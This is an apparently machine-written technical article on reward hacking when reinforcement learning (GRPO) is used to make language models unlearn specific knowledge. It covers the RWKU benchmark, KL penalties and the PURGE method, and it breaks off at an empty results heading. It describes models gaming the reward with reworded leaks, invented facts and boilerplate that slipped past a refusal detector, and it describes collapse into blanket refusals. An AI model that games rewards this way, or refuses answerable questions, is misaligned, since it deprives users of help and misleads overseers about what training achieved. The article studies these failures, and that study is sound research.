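# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for knowledge unlearning: why penalising disclosure alone is not enough

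## Knowledge unlearning as a reinforcement learning task

Knowledge unlearning aims to make a trained language model stop producing specific knowledge, such as details of one person's life, while keeping its other abilities unchanged. Since 2025, several research groups have attempted this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule (the reward) scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest reward for unlearning is a disclosure penalty, which lowers an answer's score based only on whether it reveals the target knowledge. This penalty does not specify what the model should write instead, so training can settle on answers that get full marks but are useless.

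Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that interpretation as still under debate. Copyright is another motive, and the Harry Potter books are a standard test case. A third is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

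The direct remedy would be to remove the offending texts from the training data and train a new model from scratch. For a large model this is very expensive, and thousands of people might each file a request. The texts are also hard to find because a single fact may have reached the model through many documents, a problem that Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, compare to looking for a needle in a haystack. The training corpora of most open models are not public either, so outsiders cannot search them.

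### Deleting knowledge and changing behaviour

Formal definitions of unlearning still use retraining as the standard. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ everything else. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, Xu, Du and colleagues call a method exact if the model it produces is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on $D_r$ alone, and approximate if the two are only close. Exact unlearning is mostly infeasible for today's language models, so nearly all practical work is approximate.

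Bogen and colleagues make a different distinction, between removing the influence of data from a model's parameters and suppressing content in its outputs. Neither guarantees the other. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him, because models generalise. Conversely, a model may stop naming a person's birthplace while its parameters still encode it. Reinforcement learning is a form of suppression. Its reward depends only on the text of the answers, so a perfect score is evidence about the model's behaviour but doesn't show whether its parameters still encode the knowledge.

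The data in this line of work are mostly questions. The forget set holds questions about the target, and the retain set holds questions the model must still be able to answer. A retain set of unrelated questions does little to teach the model where forgetting should stop, so researchers add a boundary set of permitted questions written to resemble those in the forget set. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusal on the forget set and ordinary answers elsewhere. It used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite questions about Stephen King as questions about people such as J.K. Rowling, because a model that had learned to refuse questions about King also tended to refuse similar questions that it should have answered.

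### The RWKU benchmark

The Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (RWKU) recurs throughout this literature. Its targets are 200 famous people, whom Jin and colleagues chose by Wikipedia page traffic so that any mainstream model would know them. The benchmark supplies only the target and the original model, with no texts to forget or retain. Anyone who needs training material has to generate it, usually by prompting the model itself.

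GPT-4 drafted the test questions, or probes, from Wikipedia passages. The benchmark's makers then kept only the forget probes that Llama 3 8B could answer and checked them by hand.

| Probe | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 3,268 | Complete a sentence from the target's Wikipedia page |
| Question answering | 2,879 | Answer a reworded question about the target |
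| Adversarial | 6,984 | Answer a question built to coax the knowledge out |
| Neighbour | 11,379 | Answer about closely related things that should survive |

The adversarial probes come in nine types. Some add a command before the question or an encouraging phrase after it; others assign the model a role, offer multiple choices, swap in aliases, give background hints, put a solved example first, or switch to French, German or Spanish. The reverse query describes the person and asks for the name. Neighbour probes test the precision of unlearning. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

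The score for all of these is ROUGE-L recall, a measure of word overlap. It is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference (gaps allowed), divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Stephen King", an answer containing the full name scores 1, and "Stephen Hawking" scores 0.5. "The Maine novelist who also wrote *Misery*" scores 0, although it identifies him. A refusal and a helpful paragraph on horror fiction also score 0. A low score on the forget probes therefore shows that the reference words are missing, but not what replaced them. RWKU also tests general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and fluency, and it includes membership inference attacks, which try to infer from the model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data.

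### From gradient ascent to reinforcement learning

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the common methods, reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget texts, which makes their words less likely. That loss has no upper limit, and the push does not weaken once a text is already improbable. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way lost their usefulness on other questions and eventually produced gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse. Their method multiplies the same gradient by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the text becomes unlikely, which slows the collapse exponentially. Refusal tuning, also known as rejection tuning, trains the model on forget questions paired with "I do not know the answer." When Jin and colleagues applied full fine-tuning to Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent cut the overall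 forget score from 79.6 to 41.9, negative preference optimisation to 26.2 and refusal tuning to 33.1, while the neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 79.0, 72.6 and 67.4 respectively. The refusal-tuned model scored only 13.4 on direct questions but 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank probes, so the knowledge could still be retrieved by asking the model to complete a sentence. All three methods train on fixed texts and never score what the model goes on to write. Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticised the incoherent, evasive or invented replies that resulted and the need for large forget and retain sets. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers on any criterion a program or a judge can apply, and *What Should LLMs Forget*, a paper from October 2026, attributes its spread to that flexibility and the prospect of needing little data. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas,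 Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) added that a program can check whether forbidden words are absent much as it checks a sum, and they built their method, PURGE, on that check.

### One step of GRPO

Most of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. The "policy" is the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The settings below are from *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026), which used them for unlearning.

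A step begins with sampling. For one question the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, eight in their runs, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ. The reward function then gives each answer a score $r_i$. Next comes the advantage, which measures how far an answer stands above or below its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

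Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a model that is supposed to forget Stephen King gives four answers to "Who wrote *The Shining*?" Three name him, and the fourth talks about haunted-hotel stories in general. A disclosure penalty gives the general answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the general answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5 here, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The numbers would be the same if the fourth answer were a refusal or a string of nonsense.

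Only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which four answers each earn a reward of 10, so all four advantages are zero and the policy does not change. Adding a fifth answer with a reward of 9.9 changes the advantages to +0.5 for the first four and −2.0 for the fifth. The model therefore learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, whether the answers are all excellent or all terrible, while a trivial difference in reward can produce a strong update.

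The update applies an answer's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the example, the harmless words in the three leaking answers get the same −0.58 as "King", a bluntness that *What Should LLMs Forget* criticises because the signal cannot single out the tokens that carry the knowledge. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability now to its probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

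$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a token in a winning answer has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, pushing it further earns nothing. For a token in a losing answer the pressure stops at 0.8. Clipping keeps one batch of samples from throwing the model far off course.

The last component is the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a frozen copy, the reference policy. For each token it is $\beta(e^{\Delta} - \Delta - 1)$, where $\Delta$ is the log-probability under the reference minus the log-probability under the current model. The penalty is zero where the two agree and positive everywhere else. Balbastre and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. If training has halved a token's probability, the penalty is about 0.012, which is small compared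 with advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss rather than the reward, so it does not affect the advantages. In a unanimous group, only the penalty contributes to the update, and it pulls the model back towards its starting point.

### What the model samples, training can reinforce

Supervised training, including refusal tuning, uses target answers written in advance. Each update makes the target answer more probable, however unlikely the model was to produce it. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it scores answers sampled from the current model or a very recent version of it. If the model never samples an answer, that answer gets no score, and GRPO does not directly make it more or less probable.

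If a model gives a useful general answer one time in a hundred, a group of eight answers contains none about 92% of the time. At one in a thousand, the figure is above 99%. Balbastre and colleagues use the term "policy support" for the answers that appear often enough for training to find them, and even a well-designed reward cannot reinforce answers outside it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, when they tried to make models forget textbook procedures such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. Their reward was 1 for a readable answer that revealed nothing about the algorithm and 0 for anything else. In early attempts, the first answers typically scored 0, which left almost nothing to learn from.

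The usual solution is a warm start, a short supervised stage that makes the desired kind of answer more likely before reinforcement learning begins. Zhao and colleagues used refusal-style replies for this stage, as did Zhang, Jin and colleagues, who found that pretrained models rarely refuse on their own. The choice of warm-start answers therefore already influences the outcome, because reinforcement learning then samples and reinforces those answers.

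Off-policy methods learn from answers that an earlier policy produced, and they can be combined with on-policy training. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store groups of answers with low average reward and replay them later in training, reweighting each answer by how much more or less likely it has since become. They do this because late in on-policy training, easy questions yield near-equal rewards, and so advantages close to zero, while hard questions near the boundary still need training.

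On-policy training is attractive for unlearning because it tends to disturb other abilities less than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model, whereas supervised training can end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces the benefit to the on-policy data itself. If the same bias holds in unlearning, it should help preserve performance on the retain set, but it will also steer training towards the nearest behaviour that earns reward, which may not be helpful.

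*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as maximising a proxy for the real objective while degrading or bypassing that objective. A degenerate policy is a settled way of answering that earns high reward but is useless or still leaks the knowledge it was meant to withhold. Balbastre and colleagues saw an example in a small model they had trained to forget Karl Marx, using a reward that discouraged both forbidden words and refusals. Asked how the Industrial Revolution shaped Marx's view of capitalism, the model apologised, referred to an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security" and offered to help with something else. The reply gave the user no useful information, but the classifier meant to detect refusals did not flag it.

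## Why a disclosure penalty does not settle what the model says instead

A disclosure penalty scores all non-disclosing answers alike, so the reward does not determine which of them the model will write. In the ideal solution, the reference policy determines this. The trained model stops disclosing and keeps its other answers in their original proportions. Actual training can do worse because it tends to favour short answers and answers that were already common.

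### The ideal solution

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, $\beta$ times a divergence that is zero only when the two policies are identical. Exactly one policy maximises this objective:

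$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second part costs nothing only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference", because it takes each answer's original probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward.

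The simplest disclosure penalty is binary. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write it as a reward of 1 for an answer that contains no item from a list of forbidden words and phrases, and 0 for any other answer. Call an answer that passes this check clean. The formula then multiplies the probability of every clean answer by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}$, which cancels when we compare two of them:

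$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

If the original model refused three times as often as it gave a useful general answer, the ideal unlearned model does so too.

Suppose the reference policy names the target in 90% of its answers to a forget question. It leaks the knowledge in unlisted words in 5%, refuses in 3%, gives a useful answer about the broader topic in 1%, and writes something incoherent in 1%. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier for clean answers is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

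| Kind of answer | Reference policy | Ideal policy, disclosure penalty only | Ideal policy, with a further 0.5 for useful broader answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the target | 90% | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| Leaks in unlisted words | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| Refuses | 3% | 30% | 2% |
| Useful broader answer | 1% | 10% | 94% |
| Incoherent | 1% | 10% | 0.6% |

With the disclosure penalty alone, a search for listed words would find almost nothing, even though half of the answers still leak the knowledge and only a tenth are useful.

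Choosing a different $\beta$ does not improve this mix. It only changes how often the model still names the target. If a share $A$ of the reference policy's answers are clean, the ideal share after training is

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A)+A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Dymetman calculates that a model with $A=0.1$ needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23 to reach 90% clean answers, while a model with $A=0.5$ reaches it at 0.45. Without a KL penalty, no single policy is best, because always giving the same refusal scores as well as any other mixture of clean answers.

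GRPO does not maximise exactly this objective, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. With a binary reward, this changes how strongly training favours clean answers, but not the optimal mix among them. This is because, for any given share of clean answers, the policy closest to the reference keeps the reference's relative proportions among them.

### What a bonus for useful answers does

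The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a second term to the reward, a bonus of 0.5 for useful broader answers. The bonus multiplies the weight of these answers by a further $e^{5}$, about 148, which raises their share from 10% to 94%. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* to prove that rewarding a broader category reduces invented objects.

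The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to $\beta$. With $\beta=0.23$, the same bonus of 0.5 multiplies the weight of useful answers by about 9, and they reach only 47%. Under GRPO the multipliers would differ, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bonus and the rest of the reward.

Any response that the detector accepts as a useful broader answer gets the bonus, even if it is a leak. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts a fifth of the reworded leaks, and these accepted leaks made up 1% of the reference policy's answers. With $\beta=0.1$, they get the same factor of 148 as the useful answers, and the ideal policy then consists of 49% useful answers and 49% wrongly accepted leaks. If the accepted leaks had made up only 0.1% of the reference policy's answers, they would still make up almost 9% of the ideal policy's.

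### Degenerate policies

Six degenerate policies can avoid a word-based disclosure penalty. The answers below are invented replies to "Who wrote *The Shining*?" from a model that is supposed to forget Stephen King.

| Degenerate policy | Example | Added check that can still accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded leak | "A former schoolteacher from Maine, famous for horror." | A refusal detector, or a usefulness judge that ignores leaks |
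| Blanket refusal | "I can't help with that." | A judge that looks only for leaks |
| Boilerplate | "As an AI, I aim to follow all relevant guidelines." | A refusal detector |
| Terse fragment | "It is a novel." | A judge that looks only for leaks, or a reward for refusing |
| Nonsense | "Hotel the winter of of typewriter." | A judge that looks only for leaks, or a refusal detector |
| Invented fact | "Agatha Christie wrote it in 1931." | A refusal detector, or a judge of style that does not check facts |

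Balbastre and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for refusing and asked it how Marlon Brando's method acting had influenced film. It answered, "This method is transformative." Their refusal detector counted this as a refusal, so the model got the reward without declining to answer. The detector made the opposite error on the Karl Marx boilerplate.

Some deployments may require the model to refuse, especially for a question like the one above, which has no direct answer except the forbidden one. But the policy is degenerate when the model also refuses questions it could have answered usefully without the target knowledge.

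### Common answers become more common

The ideal solution assumes that training finds the best policy. The simplest version of policy-gradient training, with no KL term, already behaves differently. Imagine a model that is just a table with one adjustable score $z_i$ for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Following the gradient of the average reward changes each score at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. From this, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the balance between any two answers shifts:

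$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r)$$

If both answers earn the same reward $r$, the right-hand side is $(p_i-p_j)(r-\bar r)$. As long as the model sometimes discloses, a clean answer scores above average, so the expression is positive whenever $i$ is more likely than $j$. The more likely answer gains faster because the model samples it more often, and each sample reinforces it.

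This rule gives a much worse result than the ideal solution when applied to the invented example, with each kind of answer as one row of the table. By the time naming has fallen from 90% to 1%, reworded leaks make up 91% of the answers, refusals 6%, and useful and incoherent answers 1% each. Useful answers still make up 1% of the total, as they did at the start, but their share of the answers that avoid naming has dropped from a tenth to about a hundredth. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this process but not its average path.

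The answer that comes to dominate depends on how the probability is distributed over individual wordings. Refusals often share one stock sentence, whereas there are many ways to leak a fact or discuss horror fiction. Suppose that all the refusals in the example are one sentence, and that the leaks, useful answers and incoherent answers each come in a thousand equally likely wordings. The stock refusal is then by far the most likely clean answer. When naming has fallen to 1%, the refusal accounts for 87% of the output and all the leaks together for 8%. The same penalty and the same overall percentages can therefore lead to either leaking or refusal collapse.

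Unlike entries in a table, a real model's answers share parameters, so reinforcing one useful paragraph also makes similar paragraphs more likely, and the calculation probably overstates the advantage of a stock sentence. Small experiments still show the predicted concentration. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO to train a softmax policy with three correct outputs and a larger number of wrong ones. The policy eventually put most of its probability on the correct output that had been most likely at the start. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, and it settled on one of them even though the objective included a bonus for varied behaviour. For language models, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves in a simplified setting that a correct answer gains probability in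 proportion to its probability under the base model.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is true if the objective is average reward alone. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps all the clean answers for any positive $\beta$. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the frequency of the outcome, so that rare outcomes get more credit. At the resulting equilibrium, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward before this division. In the invented example, leaks, refusals, useful answers and incoherent answers would each make up 25% of the output. The answers would be more varied, but three-quarters would still be bad because all four types have the same reward before the division.

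A KL penalty may also fail to produce the ideal mix in practice. A language model writes one token at a time, and Dymetman argues that the ideal policy can be impossible to produce with any setting of the model's parameters. Researchers suspect this happens even with rules as simple as checking for a specific word, as a word-based disclosure penalty does. To preserve the proportions among all clean answers, the model would have to coordinate its choices at every token, which is much harder than repeating one clean answer. When $\beta$ is small, any gain in the pass rate outweighs the KL penalty for losing variety, so training moves towards a few answers that are easy to write.

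Dymetman demonstrated this with sequences of three symbols, which passed if the first symbol matched the last. The policy chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not compare the last symbol with the first. With $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. With $\beta=0.1$, it put 97% on a single sequence, although nine were valid and the policy could have come much closer to the ideal mix. He presents the extension to large models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

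### Short answers and the pull of the reference

How an implementation averages its loss can favour short answers. Zaradoukas et al. and Jia et al. both average over the tokens within each answer before averaging over the group, so each token in an answer with advantage $A$ and length $|y|$ gets a weight of $A/|y|$. If a ten-token refusal and a 200-token explanation have the same advantage, each token of the refusal gets twenty times the weight. The same division weakens the per-token penalty on long answers that disclose the target.

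Balbastre and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal weight. Their word-list penalty and their reward for refusing still generally produced fewer tokens than their other rewards, so length normalisation is not the only cause. Refusing takes few words, and every extra sentence is another chance to use a listed word. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing one, a one-sentence answer contains none 90% of the time, and a ten-sentence answer only 35% of the time.

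The KL penalty causes a different problem on forget questions. In the method that Zaradoukas and colleagues describe, the reference policy is the model from which they want to remove the knowledge, so staying close to it on these questions means continuing to disclose. The effect is small if the model already gives clean answers fairly often, as the invented example shows. But if the reference policy gives a clean answer only once in a thousand, the ideal policy with $\beta=0.1$ still names the target in 4% of its answers. With $\beta=0.23$, which was enough for 90% clean answers in the earlier calculation, only about 7% are clean.

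The KL penalty keeps pulling the model towards the reference after training has succeeded. When every answer in a group is clean, only this penalty acts, and it makes disclosure more likely again until some disclosing answers reappear in the samples. A warm start reduces this effect if it makes disclosure less common. Balbastre and colleagues use the policy at the start of GRPO as the reference, so in their warm-started runs the penalty pulls towards the warm-started model instead of the original one.

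Outside unlearning, too, the value of a strong KL penalty depends on what the reference policy already does. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model. On a meal-planning task, the strongest penalty preserved the variety of the initial policy's solutions, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with a method that replayed earlier correct solutions. A model that nearly always names the target is a poor reference for forget questions, just as a model that rarely finds the answer is a poor reference for mathematics.

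Many developers now omit the KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent examples, and says that in his own team's experiments a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. He also argues that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. That argument applies poorly to a reward based on a word list, because the program verifies that the words are absent but does not check whether the answer is useful and free of the knowledge.

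### When a group carries no signal

Even a well-chosen bonus needs groups with differing rewards, which for a binary reward means at least one success and one failure. If each answer independently earns the reward with probability $p$, the probability of such a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The term $p^G$ is the chance that every answer succeeds, and $(1-p)^G$ the chance that every answer fails.

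| Chance that one answer earns the reward | Group size | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 99% |
| 10% | 8 | 57% |
| 1% | 8 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 3% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets a mixed group only 8% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses a working rule that at least 80% of groups should be mixed. With groups of eight, that requires a success rate between roughly 18% and 82%.

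Groups without a signal are common. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 69% of 800 groups of four answers to school mathematics problems were unanimous. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 85% at the worst point of its training runs. It links the problem to long supervised training beforehand, which can leave a model with too little variety in its answers. A warm start for unlearning therefore has to make the desired answer more common without making all the answers alike.

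A mixed group gives a reasonably strong signal even if only one answer succeeds, so the difficulty is getting that one success. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ successes in $G$ answers. One success in eight gives 0.33, about two-thirds of the maximum of 0.5 for an even split.

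This can undermine a multi-term reward even when its ideal solution looks excellent. In the invented example, 10% of the original model's answers are clean but only 1% are useful. A group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one clean answer and an 8% chance of containing at least one useful answer. In about half of all groups, the update therefore reinforces leaks, refusals or nonsense, with no useful answer to reinforce instead. Those answers become more common before the bonus has had much effect.

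Actual training falls further short of the ideal policy as useful answers become rarer. Suppose useful answers start at one in a million. With $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of 1.14 would be enough for the ideal policy to give them half the time. But a training run would need about 125,000 groups of eight to produce one useful answer on average. Balbastre and colleagues scored at most 9,600 answers in each run, and stopped a run early if no more than 5% of groups in the first pass through the data had differing rewards. They also tried groups of 16 and 32 on their larger models, but this did not solve the problem.

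*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes another solution, which is to give every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group in which every answer fails then still produces an update. In unlearning, that update would make eight disclosing answers less likely without favouring any particular replacement, so the probability would shift to whatever else the model tends to write. Balbastre and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that GRPO can strengthen existing tendencies even when the reward has little to do with the task.

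### Can enough terms make a reward safe?

An obvious response to each degenerate policy is to add a term that penalises it. A theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, limits how far this can go. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average reward under the proxy used for training. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

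$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

A disclosure penalty easily meets this definition. Suppose one model gives useful broader answers 95% of the time and names the target in the other 5%, while another refuses every question. Under the penalty, the first model gets an average reward of 0.95 and the second gets 1. Someone who values useful answers and gets nothing from refusals will prefer the first model, unless one disclosure is bad enough to outweigh 19 useful answers.

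The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that at least one policy in the set can have its action probabilities changed slightly in any way without leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either at least one is trivial, meaning it gives all the policies the same value, or they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. A proxy that omits part of the true objective will therefore nearly always disagree with it about some pair of policies. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because those sets also contain open sets.

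Text generation with a maximum length fits this description. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The set of all policies that give every token nonzero probability is open. But a particular neural network can produce only some of these policies, and the set it can produce may contain no open set. In that case the theorem does not apply, and Skalse and colleagues give examples of such restricted sets where its conclusion holds and others where it fails.

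For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes a degenerate case where the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The correction leaves the main theorem intact.

In Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot, adding a reward term can help. The owner values cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, this proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. Adding an equal reward for the bedroom removes every such disagreement, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns no reward, provided the robot either always cleans a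 given room or never does.

The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The improved proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so it ranks the worse robot higher. A language model that samples its answers also acts at random, so the guarantee does not cover it. Adding a term for refusals or usefulness can correct a particular ranking mistake, but on a sufficiently broad set of policies, some mistakes will remain unless the combined reward ranks all of them exactly as the true objective does.

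The theorem does not measure how serious the remaining mistakes are or how likely training is to reach them. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". An added term may still be worthwhile if the model rarely samples the degenerate policies that remain, or if those policies do little harm. For learned rewards, which they consider almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend training in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

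## PURGE and its successors: penalising listed words

Zaradoukas and colleagues published PURGE (Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure) in January 2026. It is the purest example of a disclosure penalty because its reward depends only on whether an answer contains a listed item. A follow-up in July graded the penalty by how much an answer reveals, and in October a method called KARU applied the penalty to single tokens instead of whole answers.

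### Making the list

RWKU supplies no texts about its targets, so PURGE builds each list from the model's own answers to questions in the benchmark's refusal-tuning data. Following an instruction to avoid generic terms such as "book" or "author", GPT-4 extracts from these answers up to 100 names, titles, places and other items that uniquely characterise the target. The researchers then check the results by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive items. The list therefore reflects what the model tends to reveal, and misses anything the model knows but did not mention.

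The reward is 1 for an answer with no listed item and 0 for any other. In the paper's example, the list contains "Apple" and "rich man", so "rich man" scores 0 and "man" scores 1. Scoring "man" as 1 is reasonable because the word alone identifies nobody, but the rule also passes "wealthy man", which means the same as the forbidden phrase. It can also pass part of a listed phrase when that part reveals the secret. If the list contains Stephen King's pen name, "Richard Bachman", but not the surname separately, "Bachman" scores 1. Balbastre and colleagues, who reuse PURGE's lists, warn that aliases and paraphrases may pass.

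The result may also depend on which model extracts the items. Zaradoukas and colleagues repeated the procedure for Stephen King with five other language models. After training, the fill-in-the-blank forget score ranged from 0.27 with DeepSeek R1's list to 0.46 with the lists from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3, though they described the performance as stable. DeepSeek's list also gave the lowest fill-in-the-blank score on neighbouring knowledge, 0.47, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the others. Some of this variation could be chance, because the comparison covers only one target.

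### What the theorems cover

The first theorem concerns $p_t$, the probability that an answer contains a listed item after $t$ updates. For GRPO it gives

$$p_T\le(1-\eta\epsilon)^T\,p_0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ the clipping threshold. This is geometric decay. If $\eta\epsilon$ were 0.01, for example, the bound would halve about every 69 updates.

The proof assumes that, because of the zero reward and the clipping, each update multiplies the probability of every forbidden answer by at most $1-\eta\epsilon$. But clipping limits how far an update can usefully go and does not guarantee a minimum decrease. For example, if every answer in a group contains a listed item, the reward has no effect.

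Zaradoukas and colleagues expect some leakage in practice, because finite groups, noise and the KL penalty keep pulling the model back towards its original behaviour. They model this by mixing in a fixed share of the original model's answers. In the limit, their bound becomes the original model's rate of forbidden answers, so a model that had forgotten nothing would also satisfy it. They count the theorem as confirmed when the reward after training exceeds the original model's, but a higher reward shows only that listed items became rarer.

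The second theorem concerns utility. For any measure of usefulness between 0 and 1, the average change on retain questions, $\Delta_u$, satisfies

$$\Delta_u\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}})}$$

With a measured divergence of about 0.05, the bound is 0.158. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe this as a relative drop of at most 16%, but the theorem limits the absolute change. The original model scored 0.348 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so a loss of 0.158 would be 45% of its score. The theorem also requires the divergence on retain questions, but the published curves show it during training on questions about the target. If 0.05 is an average per token, as the paper's estimator suggests, the divergence over a 20-token answer is about 1 and the bound rises to 0.71.

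Neither theorem constrains what replaces the forbidden words. The first limits only their total probability. The second could in principle apply to forget questions too, but it becomes uninformative when forgetting succeeds. Reducing forbidden answers from 90% to 1% requires a divergence of at least 2.2, which raises the bound above 1, so it permits any change in usefulness. A model could refuse every forget question, or answer each one falsely, and still be consistent with both theorems.

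### Results on RWKU

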